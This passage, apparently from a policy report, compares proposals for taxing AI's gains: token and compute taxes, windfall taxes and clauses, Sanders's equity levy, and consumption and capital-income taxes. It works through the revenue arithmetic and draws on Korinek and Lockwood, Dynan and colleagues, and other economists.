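Most other token tax proposals are much vaguer. The Oxford professor Ben Ansell proposes one in *Taxing times*, a paper from IPPR, a British think tank close to the prime minister. IPPR estimates in its summary that a tax on gambling winnings would raise £1 billion to £3 billion, but the summary gives neither a rate nor a revenue estimate for the token tax. If British users accounted for 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales, a 3% tax on those sales would raise about $160 million a year.

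Ansell thinks such a tax would probably need international cooperation. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) quotes the paper's warning that British firms would otherwise pay a tax that their foreign rivals did not. Ansell also suggests an "AI unearned rents tax" for an extreme future in which so few people own AI's wealth that most people could not afford to keep spending without such a tax.

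Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, suggested charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process, according to Bloomberg Government. If the unit is a token, a tax of a tenth of a cent would come to $1,000 per million tokens, forty times the $25 that Anthropic charged for output from Claude Opus 4.6. A tax of a ten-thousandth of a cent would add 4% to that price.

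Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, wants a token tax on commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay a 10% token tax. A 10% tax on Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales would raise almost $11 billion a year if customers bought as much as before.

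One bill that does have a revenue estimate would tax suppliers instead. According to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Representative Andrea Salinas proposes a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity larger data centres use. She projects that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. That is more than half of what a 3% tax on Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales would raise, though some of the electricity runs ordinary websites and storage rather than AI.

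### Windfall taxes and the Windfall Clause

A windfall profit tax applies only to profit above some allowance, so how much it raises depends largely on the allowance. One method sets the allowance at a normal return on the money investors have put in. Investors had put about $260 billion into Anthropic by the end of November. If a normal return is 10% a year, the first $26 billion of annual profit would be free of the windfall tax. If the company made a profit of $60 billion in a year, a 50% tax on the remaining $34 billion would raise $17 billion.

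Another method compares a company's profit with its profits in earlier years. That may work for an oil company whose profits jump during a war. Anthropic has no earlier profits, so the whole $60 billion would count as a windfall and the tax would raise $30 billion, some of it from the return investors needed.

Either version raises nothing from a company that is losing money. The first also makes no allowance for the risk that investors took. If they backed five companies with $260 billion each and four failed, they would need $130 billion a year from the fifth to earn 10% on all five investments. None of a $60 billion profit would be a windfall, but the tax would still take $17 billion.

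Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company would commit by contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of world output. That threshold is now over $1 trillion a year, many times the $60 billion in annual profit that Anthropic's share price implies.

If a company had promised 20% of its profits above $1.2 trillion and earned $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion. It would owe nothing below the threshold, so it might sign while such profits still seemed unlikely. The promise would also have little effect on investment, because investors give little weight to remote outcomes. Enforcement would be difficult, because a company earning 1% of world output would have a lot of money to spend on getting out of its promise, and could try to book its profits in a business that had never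 signed.

The clause therefore insures against premise 2 failing badly. It would raise nothing if many companies each made moderately large profits, even if those profits totaled several trillion dollars.

### What a share levy takes

A share is valuable because it entitles its owner to future profits. A levy on shares therefore takes the same money as a profit tax, only earlier, and the market's estimate of those profits determines what the shares are worth. Sanders nonetheless described his levy on the companies' stock as a tax on something "far more valuable" than profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

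Suppose a provider has an even chance of earning $200 billion over its lifetime, in today's money, or nothing. Its shares are worth $100 billion. A government could take half in three ways:

| | If the company succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tax profits at 50% | $100 billion | nothing |
| Take half the shares and keep them | $100 billion | nothing |
| Take half the shares and sell them now | $50 billion | $50 billion |

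The average is $50 billion in every case. Selling the shares immediately gives the government money before the company has earned any, and leaves the buyer with the risk. If investors have overestimated AI profits, as they overestimated technology profits in the late 1990s, an early sale would raise more than a profit tax would.

The share levy would come on top of ordinary corporate tax. The government would take 21 cents of each dollar of profit in tax and own half of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of 60.5 cents. The share price already reflects the corporate tax.

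Under Sanders's bill, Anthropic would issue new shares to the government, and no cash would leave the company. Anthropic had about 18 billion shares at the November price of $83, counting those it had promised but not yet issued, and it would eventually issue the government another 18 billion. Each existing share would then represent half as large a stake in the company and, if nothing else changed, would be worth $41.50.

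Paying money out of the fund would be harder than putting shares into it. The bill allows Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, provided this does not require the fund to sell shares. To pay out $350 billion from dividends alone, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive the other half. Nvidia's entire operating profit in its latest financial year was $130 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no operating profit. In the early years the government would have to borrow against the shares, sell some or pay much less than $1,000 a person.

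Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose proposal Sanders adapted, argue in their LPE Project essay that the fund could regularly sell shares without weakening its influence. That would be true for small sales, but selling 5% of its shares every year would reduce the fund's stake from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

### The case for public shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *Sharing the Algorithm* that the main advantage of a share levy is that it reaches companies before they make a profit. They note that Uber and Amazon lost money for years, and paid little income tax, while becoming dominant. A levy on shares would give the public a stake from the start. It could also reach activities abroad more easily than an income tax, since a shareholder owns part of the whole company.

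They also think it would be simple to collect. Large companies issue shares routinely, and the government can take a fixed fraction of a company without knowing what it is worth. A cash tax on the same wealth would require a valuation, and the owners might have to sell shares to pay it.

AI companies trained their models on the public's writing, pictures and conversations, mostly without asking. Besides raising revenue, shared ownership would, in Bearer-Friend and Polcz's view, compensate everyone whose work went into the models, including people who could never prove a particular loss in court. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also want public representatives on company boards, who could learn of a harmful plan before the company carried it out.

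AI companies have endorsed parts of the idea. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI, according to the sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders he agreed in principle with some public ownership, though not with 50%. He and President Trump then said the administration was working on a voluntary scheme.

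A public wealth fund takes from providers only if it gets their shares for less than they are worth. If the Treasury borrowed $100 billion and bought Anthropic shares at the market price, the sellers would be no poorer. The public would own a risky investment and owe $100 billion. It would gain if AI companies did better than investors expected and lose if they did worse. If the companies donated the shares, the public would gain from the start.

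Bearer-Friend and Polcz distrust a voluntary scheme for other reasons. They expect companies to offer non-voting shares, or a portion of revenue, in private deals that a later administration could cancel. They suspect the companies would want lighter regulation in return. A company would also be free to offer less than a tax would take.

### Objections to the levy

Anthropic's share sale showed how uncertain the value of such a fund would be. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reported the company's first price range, $70 to $78 a share. A few weeks earlier, some people had mentioned a value of $2 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) put the same offer at up to $1.02 trillion. At $78 a share, $1.4 trillion implies about 18 billion shares and $1.02 trillion about 13 billion. The difference presumably consists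 of shares that Anthropic had promised to staff and other investors but had not yet issued. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the company sold its shares above the range eight days after the range was reported.

Half of Anthropic was therefore worth anything from $510 billion to $1 trillion within a few weeks. The government could still collect the shares despite this uncertainty, but the yearly payments would be unreliable. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would indeed have paid nothing for its shares, but if their value fell by half, so would the 5% payout, and any health or housing programme that depended on it would lose half of that funding.

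The effect on investment is more serious. A one-time levy that nobody expected would leave existing data centres in place, but under Sanders's levy a company would also have to give the fund an equal number of shares whenever it issued new ones.

Suppose a public fund owns half of a company worth $1,500 billion, and the company sells $100 billion of new shares to build data centres. If the data centres are worth exactly what they cost, the company is now worth $1,600 billion. The fund still owns half, or $800 billion, and the new investors own $100 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $700 billion, which is $50 billion less than they had. They come out ahead only if the $100 billion investment adds more than $200 billion to the company's value.

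Borrowing the money avoids this, because the company issues no shares. An investment of $100 billion then has to be worth only a little more than $100 billion to be worthwhile. The levy would therefore push companies that already have enormous computing commitments to take on more debt. It would also make paying staff in shares more expensive, since for each share given to an employee, the company would have to issue another to the fund.

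The bill would also make Google and Microsoft separate their AI businesses from the rest of the company within 90 days, so those businesses could no longer rely on profits from advertising or office software. A smaller company would lose half of its shares on reaching $200 million in AI sales, which would give a founder whose company has $190 million in AI sales a strong reason to stop growing. The Center Square quotes critics who expect the levy to drive AI companies abroad. The bill has rules against moving a company's headquarters to escape the tax, but they could not stop founders from starting new companies in other countries.

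Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that a levy would reduce investment and might slow AI, but they consider this less harmful than leaving AI's present harms unaddressed. They also expect a lawsuit claiming that the government is taking private property without paying for it. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, but no court has decided whether shares in a particular company are close enough to money to count as a tax payment.

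The other main dispute is over control. Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not intend the government to get a controlling stake, but half the votes in a company comes very close to one when the rest are spread among many shareholders. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would use those votes to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial health. The directors it chose could put these goals ahead of profit. People who want AI companies to behave differently may think that is the best part of the bill, but every costly decision would also reduce the value of the public's shares.

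The same fund would also own half of every large American provider. If OpenAI cut its prices to win customers from Anthropic, the fund would lose at Anthropic some of what it gained at OpenAI, and lower prices would reduce its income from both. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the fund would still have a financial interest in high prices. That interest would weaken the competition that now gives users most of AI's value.

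In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since made large gains in the midterm elections. But the Sanders and Casar bills expire when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### When a tax on monopoly profit is enough

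In the model by Jackson and Kanik described earlier, a monopolist's profit can compensate the workers AI replaces only once AI is productive enough. The simplest version, which they use for their simulations, has two equally large groups of workers. AI can replace the first, here called clerks. The second, here called engineers, can either build AI or work in the rest of the economy. Before AI, each group earns 50 out of a total income of 100.

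The first column of the table shows AI's productivity, where 1 is the level at which firms first find it worth using. The next three columns apply if one company controls AI, and the last applies if many providers compete, which leaves them no profit to tax. The other figures come from solving the model with Jackson and Kanik's values.

| AI productivity | Clerks' lost wages | Monopoly profit | Profit tax needed | Tax on engineers' pay needed under competition |
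|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 9 | 4 | over 100% | 22% |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | over 100% | 25% |
| 5.9 | 19 | 19 | almost 100% | 24% |
| 9 | 23 | 29 | 79% | 22% |
| 16 | 28 | 47 | 60% | 19% |

The monopolist's profit grows slowly at first because it is the margin on each unit multiplied by the number of units, and both are tiny when AI is barely better than a clerk. But every clerk's wage falls as soon as AI gets cheaper, even for those who keep their jobs, because employers won't pay them more than the AI costs. A profit tax alone can cover this loss only once AI is about six times as productive as when firms began to use it. At the current US rate of 21%, AI would have to be roughly 190 times as productive.

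A tax on the engineers' pay can raise enough to compensate the clerks at every stage, even under monopoly, because the engineers always gain more than the clerks lose. They gain because AI companies and other employers compete for them. Under competition, the tax rate needed to keep the clerks as well off as before peaks at 25% and then falls, since the engineers' wages keep growing while the clerks can't lose more than they once earned. Giving the clerks a constant share of a growing economy would instead require a rate that keeps rising.

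Jackson and Kanik also find that ending the monopoly is better than taxing part of its profit. A monopolist produces less AI to keep the price up, which leaves less income to share. After compensating the clerks, engineers would be better off under a price cap, or a tax that took all of the profit, than under any partial profit tax.

The model leaves out much that matters for real taxes. In the model, the supply of workers is fixed, so engineers don't work less or emigrate when their taxes rise, and AI requires only labour, so no supplier earns rent from scarce chips. If much of the gain goes to chip makers, as their current margins suggest, taxing engineers would not reach that share.

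### Taxes on staff and shareholders

An AI company that owes no tax itself can still be a useful source of revenue, because the government taxes its employees' pay. Anthropic's staff costs in the first half of 2026 were about 19% of its revenue, or $3.1 billion. If employees owed an average of 35% on that pay, the tax would come to about $1.1 billion, more than twice what a 3% sales tax would have raised over the same six months. Not all of that would be new revenue, because some employees would have earned high pay elsewhere. If an engineer who earns $500,000 at Anthropic could have earned $300,000 at another company, only the tax on the extra $200,000 is new.

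Shareholders' gains are potentially a much larger base. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about $1.24 trillion more than investors had put into it. If taxable Americans owned all the shares and sold them at that price, the top capital gains rate of 23.8% would bring in $295 billion. The real figure will be far lower because pension funds and charities usually owe nothing on such gains, foreign investors generally owe the United States nothing, and a Tax Foundation commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that taxable Americans owe tax only when they sell. If taxable Americans owned half the shares and sold them evenly over twenty years, the government would collect about $7 billion a year, more than twice what a 3% tax on Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales would raise now.

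Many early investors may never sell their shares. They can borrow against them to fund their spending, and when they die, their heirs owe capital gains tax only on growth after the date of death. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that Leddy cites, therefore wants Congress to tax unsold gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs.

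## Taxing the gains where they arise

If AI providers keep little of the value they create, a government can still tax the rest once it becomes another company's profit, a worker's pay, a landowner's rent or a shopper's spending. The United States already taxes all of these to some degree. It taxes pay most thoroughly and gains on shares much less, and it doesn't tax the benefit people get from a free chatbot.

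### What existing taxes already reach

| Where the gain goes | Main US tax that reaches it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting firms' profits | Federal corporate tax | Immediate deductions for equipment |
| Workers' pay | Income and payroll taxes | People who lose their jobs stop paying |
| Shareholders' gains | Taxes on dividends and on shares sold | Shares that owners never sell |
| Household spending | State sales taxes | Many services, and no national sales tax |
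| Rent on land | Local property taxes | They tax buildings as well as land |
| Rent on scarce chips | Corporate tax | Some chip and memory makers are foreign |
| Free services | None | The whole gain |

The government can tax the same gain more than once. A firm that makes extra profit by using AI pays corporate tax on it. Its shareholders often pay tax on that profit too, and they may pay sales tax when they spend what is left.

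In the earlier example, the insurer's customers gained $60,000 from lower prices and paid no tax on it. But the government does benefit if prices fall across much of the economy. Suppose AI makes a tenth of everything people buy 20% cheaper, which lowers average prices by 2%. A central bank that wants steady inflation would let other prices and wages rise by about 2% more than they otherwise would. Incomes in dollars would then be about 2% higher, and so would tax revenue.

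Free services have no price that can fall, so this does not help with the $183 billion a year that Americans gain from chatbots beyond what they pay. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes how a government can indirectly tax something it cannot tax directly, by putting a higher tax on goods that people use with it. For free chatbots, that might mean a higher tax on phones or broadband. But people who never use AI would also pay this tax, and it would take no more from someone who values a chatbot at $500 a month than from someone who values it at $5.

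### Is AI eroding the tax base?

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, as Korinek and Lockwood point out in *The future of tax policy* (2026). They worry that AI will reduce demand for human work and shrink this revenue just when more people need public support.

ITIF, which opposes a compute tax, replies that the tax base is not eroding. It calculates that labour's share of national income, about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by about 0.1% a year. ITIF adds that housing and self-employment income rose to take up the share that labour lost, so machines were not the main cause.

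ITIF's threshold is plausible. If taxes take 25% of labour income and 15% of capital income, a 5-point fall in labour's share reduces revenue by 2.4% for a given national income, roughly what a year of ordinary growth adds.

But tax revenue can rise in dollars and still grow more slowly than the economy. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) discusses an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists in which GDP in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, while labour's share drops from 60% to 45.2%. The table applies the same 25% and 15% tax rates to an economy that would produce 100 without AI.

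| | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132.4 |
| Labour income | 60 | 59.8 |
| Capital income | 40 | 72.6 |
| Tax revenue | 21 | 25.8 |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 21% | 19.5% |

Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway, and the government collects 23% more. The government would be much better off if its costs stayed the same. But if they grew with GDP, for example because it had to pay nurses and teachers enough to keep them, it would be short by about 1.5% of GDP.

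The total for labour also leaves out large differences between occupations. In the extreme scenario, office and professional occupations lose income while others gain, and replacing the lost income would take about 9% of GDP. Tabarrok thinks the problem is smaller than it looks, because over ten years many accountants will retire and young people will train as nurses instead. He accepts that this would help little by 2030.

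So ITIF is right that tax revenue is unlikely to fall soon. But its historical evidence is less useful for judging a technology that might lower labour's share by almost 4 points a year, as in the extreme scenario.

### From taxing work to taxing spending

Korinek and Lockwood ask what a government should do if labour's share of income keeps falling. In the first of their two stages, AI does more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue that the government should then rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing spending and economic rent.

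Korinek held an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when he and Lockwood published this work. He has since taken leave from the University of Virginia to join the company's staff, according to Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). The two state that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review it. Their advice would spare Anthropic a tax on its computing and on its sales to businesses, but it would allow very high taxes on any monopoly profit.

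They begin by working out the most that taxes on labour can raise. If s is labour's share of output and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to take-home pay,

maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + εs)

With ε at 0.5, a 1% rise in take-home pay leads people to work 0.5% more.

| Labour's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
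| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

US federal, state and local taxes together raise about 25% of GDP. By this formula, labour taxes could not raise that much once labour's share fell below 29%, however high the rate. No government would want to tax wages at 80% or 90%, so in practice labour taxes would fall short well before then.

A consumption tax has a wider base than a wage tax because people pay it whatever the source of their money. Suppose the government adds 25% to all prices. A worker who earns $100 and spends it all gets $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax, the same as under a 20% wage tax. Someone who lives on inherited shares would pay no wage tax, but they pay a fifth of what they spend in consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth,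 both at the same rate.

They prefer this to taxing the income from capital, because a tax on the normal return penalises people who wait before they spend. At a 5% return, $100 grows to $432 in thirty years. A 30% tax on each year's return cuts that to $281, so a saver who waits thirty years loses 35% of what they could have spent, compared with 1.4% for one who waits a year. A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction whenever people spend, so it does not discourage saving in this way.

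The consumption tax eventually falls on economic rent. A founder who turns $1 million of savings into $1 billion would pay $200 million if she spent it all. The tax also applies to wealthy people who borrow against their shares to avoid capital gains tax, since they pay it whenever they spend the borrowed money.

Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a single consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace every US tax. A tax on all personal income would need 31%, because people spend less than they earn. High rates would encourage people to deal in cash and to do things at home instead of paying for them. If such problems limit the consumption tax and wealth is very unequal, they accept a tax on the normal return as a second-best way to redistribute.

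### Land, chips and other sources of rent

Korinek and Lockwood would tax economic rent heavily at every stage. Land is the standard example. Suppose a field near a power line earns $50,000 a year as farmland but $5 million as a data-centre site. If the government takes half of the extra rent, the owner still earns far more from the data centre, and the tax doesn't reduce the supply of land. Other candidates for such a tax are radio spectrum, satellite orbits and collections of data that nobody can reproduce.

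Applying this to AI suppliers is harder. Taxing Nvidia's profit above a normal return does little harm if that profit comes from a monopoly. But part of it rewards earlier research that might have failed, and high profits today encourage other companies to design chips. Korinek and Lockwood warn against treating a supply as fixed when it is only slow to grow. A data centre's land can be taxed without reducing the amount of land, but a tax on its grid connection would reduce the reward for building more connections.

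Existing corporate taxes offer a partial solution, because they fall mostly on rent when companies can deduct the cost of their investments. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on these taxes, which would avoid the need to decide in advance which companies have a monopoly.

### Their verdicts on robot, compute and token taxes

Korinek and Lockwood judge each proposed AI tax by whether it falls on equipment or on what people consume.

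| Tax | What it falls on | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Chips and other computing equipment | Mainly for the second stage |
| Robot tax | Ownership or operation of robots | Mainly for the second stage |
| Token tax | AI use | Suitable now, but only for final consumers |
| Robot services tax | Services such as home cleaning | Suitable now, for final consumers |
| Digital services tax | Subscriptions and other digital services | Suitable now, for final consumers |

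They exempt sales between businesses because, as Diamond and Mirrlees argued in 1971, taxing inputs leads businesses to choose more expensive methods. A value-added tax (VAT), the main consumption tax in most rich countries, already works this way. Suppose the rate is 10% and a law firm pays $1,000 of VAT on a $10,000 AI bill. It charges its clients $500,000 plus $50,000 of VAT, subtracts the $1,000 it has already paid and sends the government $49,000. The government receives $50,000 in all, the same as if the AI had not been taxed.

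The exemption removes most of the base of a token tax. By stevenc81's count, Americans spent $49 billion on AI in 2025, of which consumers spent only $12 billion. A 10% tax on consumer spending would have raised at most $1.2 billion, compared with $4.9 billion from a tax on all AI spending. Such a tax would hardly be worth setting up on its own. It makes more sense as part of a general consumption tax, which would also cover the legal advice and insurance that businesses produce with AI.

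A token tax on businesses might still be useful for influencing how companies develop and use AI. Korinek and Lockwood discuss earlier work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, which found that taxing technologies that replace workers can encourage companies to develop ones that help workers instead. Such a tax is worth some economic waste if redistributing money afterwards is costly, but it stops working once human labour has lost most of its value. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, has compared a token tax to taxes on carbon and tobacco, as a way to discourage excessive use, according to *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026), a Chinese report on a discussion at Harvard.

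### If AI systems accumulate wealth themselves

In Korinek and Lockwood's hypothetical second stage, taxing human spending is no longer enough. AI systems might run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly all the proceeds in more data centres and power plants. The same could happen if a few people owned the AI industry and already had everything they wanted to buy. Such an economy could grow enormously while paying few wages and selling little to people.

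The government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare deciding how much to tax to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. Suppose AI systems own $10 trillion of capital, which grows by 20% a year before tax, and the government takes a fixed fraction each year.

| Yearly tax on the capital | Revenue in year 1 | Revenue in year 20 |
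|---|---|---|
| 4% | $0.5 trillion | $7.1 trillion |
| 11% | $1.3 trillion | $4.6 trillion |
| 20% | $2.4 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

In the simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. It does not depend on how productive the AI is. Under a different assumption about how people weigh gains now against gains later, the best rate rises to 11% for capital that grows this fast, because people in the future will be much richer and the case for taking more today is therefore stronger.

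In his *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, questions whether the second stage makes sense. If people still control the AI, he argues, the world is so rich that a tax that slows investment is a minor concern. If they do not, he asks why the AI would let anyone tax it. That question falls outside the model, which assumes that the government can collect the tax.

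### The case against relying on consumption taxes

The usual complaint about consumption taxes is that they are regressive, because poorer people pay a larger share of their income. Under a 10% tax on all purchases, a family that spends its whole $44,000 income buys $40,000 of goods and pays $4,000 in tax, or 9% of its income. A shareholder with an income of $1 million who spends $220,000 pays $20,000, or 2%.

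Korinek and Lockwood reply that the tax should be judged together with how the government uses the revenue. If every household received a $4,000 payment, the family would pay nothing overall and the shareholder would pay $16,000. Another method is to tax each person's income minus their net saving, at rates that rise with that amount. The shareholder would then owe tax on $220,000, at a higher rate than the family.

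Neither method collects anything from the $780,000 that the shareholder saves until someone spends it. A government that needs money for laid-off workers next year may not be able to wait. The wait could be very long if AI makes a few people so rich that they cannot spend most of what they have, which is one way to reach the second stage. Both methods would also tax retired people when they spend savings on which they already paid income tax.

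Tabarrok argues that moving taxes from wages to spending would help workers more as labour's share falls. If workers earn 45% of national income and do 45% of the spending, each dollar shifted saves them a dollar in wage tax and adds 45 cents in consumption tax, so they gain 55 cents. He expects workers' shares of income and spending to match in the long run. For now, workers probably spend a larger part of their income than owners do. If they did 65% of the spending, they would gain only 35 cents.

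Weinzierl agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes, but he thinks the change would be less dramatic than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and Americans can already defer or avoid tax on much of their retirement saving. He is more concerned about how to spend the revenue. Korinek and Lockwood favour a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and their model includes no other kind of support. Weinzierl doubts that such payments would help people cope with losing their careers. He would rather have the government top up pay, including for meaningful work that is unpaid today. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a basic income of $15,000 a year for each person would cost more than $5 trillion, about as much as the federal government now collects.

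Weinzierl also defends taxes on capital. Economists usually judge a tax by its effect on people's well-being, but he argues that taxes also make the public see an economic system as legitimate. If the owners of AI became immensely rich while others lost their jobs, visibly taxing those owners might be worth some lost investment. A consumption tax could raise the same amount without making the system seem more legitimate.

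The forecast behind the framework is uncertain too. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones which finds that capital's share of income might settle well below 100% even if machines did nearly everything. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, warns against designing taxes for "outlandish" scenarios. But he agrees with Korinek and Lockwood on shifting towards taxing consumption, which he thinks is justified whatever happens with AI.

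### What AI could do for the federal debt

Dynan and colleagues tested how the existing tax system would respond to AI over thirty years. They added faster productivity growth to the CBO's projections and varied their assumptions about jobs and who receives the extra income. Productivity grows half a percentage point faster each year in the first three scenarios and a full point faster in the fourth.

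| Scenario | Extra GDP after 30 years | Who gets the extra income | Cut in debt, as points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared growth | 16% | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 |
| 2. More inequality | 16% | The richest fifth | 49 |
| 3. Job losses (2% of workers) | 16% | The richest fifth | 49 |
| 4. Capital takes all (6% of workers lose jobs) | 35% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 |
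| Variant of 4 | 35% | Workers and capital owners in the richest fifth | 94 |

Higher tax revenue explains little of the improvement. Of the 39 points in the first scenario, 2 come from revenue, 7 from the combined effect of faster growth and higher interest rates on existing debt, and 30 from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues suspect that much of this saving is illusory, because Congress has usually let most kinds of spending keep up with GDP.

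AI could also create new costs. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* accounts for longer lives, changes in how many people work and higher defence spending. Bove reports in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (2026) that AI might reduce deficits by a total of $2.2 trillion by 2036, but such disruption could erase more than half of that. The Yale Budget Lab is more optimistic. In its best case, with strong growth and no mass unemployment, debt stops rising as a share of GDP, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

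In Dynan and colleagues' results, shown in the table, debt falls further when the extra income goes to the rich, because they pay higher tax rates, but it falls less when that income comes only from capital. The fourth scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the second and reduces debt by no more. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains, debt would fall by 94 points to 81% of GDP, lower than it is today. Gordon and Patel therefore summarise the results incorrectly when they write that debt falls most when income moves from labour to capital.

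The difference comes from how lightly the United States taxes capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a new investment earning only a normal return is taxed at a federal rate of about 10%, with about 6% on equipment and 21% on buildings. Economic rent and the income from existing assets are taxed at about 28%. This combines the 21% corporate tax with a tax of roughly 9% on what shareholders receive, which is low because many of them sell late or never. Averaging the 10% and 28% rates and allowing for evasion gives 15%. By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% on all their income.

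### Taxing capital income instead of AI

Gordon and Patel conclude that taxing capital income more effectively would help the budget more than a special tax on AI. The corrected reading of the debt figures strengthens their case. In the fourth scenario, the extra capital income reaches about 26% of GDP after thirty years. Taxing it at 25.9% instead of 15% would raise another 2.8% of GDP a year if owners did not change their behavior. A 3% tax on AI sales would raise as much only if those sales were almost as large as GDP.

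Several reforms could raise the rate, such as a higher corporate tax, higher rates on dividends and capital gains, and an end to the rule that cancels the tax on gains when an owner dies. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) describes Senator Ron Wyden's proposal to tax the yearly rise in the value of listed shares, whether or not the owner sells. At today's top rate of 23.8%, a founder whose shares rose by $1 billion in a year would owe $238 million and might have to sell shares to pay it.

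Wamhoff and colleagues also want to slow down the deductions for equipment, because they think the present rules favour machines over people. A company can deduct the whole cost of a $500,000 machine at once, while a company that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years must spread the deduction over those years. But the second company also spreads its payments, so if the first pays cash for the machine, both deduct each dollar when they spend it and neither has an advantage. The rules do favour machines when a company borrows to buy one, because it gets the deduction years before it repays the loan and can usually deduct the interest too. Payroll taxes also favour machines, since they add roughly 15% to the cost of employing someone and nothing to the cost of a machine.

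Higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, and owners can move some of their capital abroad. Korinek and Lockwood's analysis helps identify the reforms that would do the least damage. Raising the 10% rate on new investments that earn a normal return would discourage people from building data centres and factories. Taxing a larger share of the rent and past gains that now bear a 28% rate would discourage much less investment, although owners who expected the change would take it into account when investing. Limiting interest deductions and taxing gains at death are closer to the second kind of reform than slowing deductions for equipment is.

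### Comparing the options

A tax that makes sense if users and adopting firms gain the most from AI may not make sense if a few providers do. The last column below covers the case where premise 1 is wrong and providers keep most of AI's value.

| Option | Gains it reaches | What it discourages | Who pays | If providers keep most of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher corporate tax | Profits of all companies | Investment, less so with immediate deductions | Shareholders and some workers | Still works |
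| Higher tax on shareholders | Dividends and rising share prices | Saving, and selling shares | Mostly wealthy households | Still works |
| Consumption tax | Any income, once people spend it | Paid work | Everyone who spends | Works slowly, as owners spend |
| Tax on land rent | Valuable sites | Very little | Landowners | Misses most of the gain |
| Special tax on providers' profits | What providers keep | AI investment, if it hits normal returns | Mostly providers' shareholders | Raises far more |
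| Token tax on consumers | Household spending on AI | AI use | Mostly users | Raises more if prices rise |

Suppose AI creates $3 trillion of value a year. In one future, providers make $66 billion of profit from it and other companies make $600 billion. In another, providers make $1,800 billion and other companies make $200 billion. An extra 10% tax on providers' profits alone would raise $7 billion in the first future and $180 billion in the second. The same tax on all these profits would raise $67 billion in the first and $200 billion in the second. The broader tax would raise more in both futures, and about ten times as much in the first, so a government that doesn't know which to expect would collect more with it.

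The broader tax would also apply to profits that have nothing to do with AI, which these figures leave out. A supermarket chain that had gained nothing from AI would pay the higher rate too. The corporate tax raises $404 billion at 21%, so another 10 points would take about $190 billion a year from existing profits if companies did not respond. Holtz-Eakin, in Bloomberg Government, doubts that AI will displace workers too quickly for governments to cope, and he sees no reason why a new source of income should make ordinary income and consumption taxes inadequate. If he is right, there is little need for such an increase yet.

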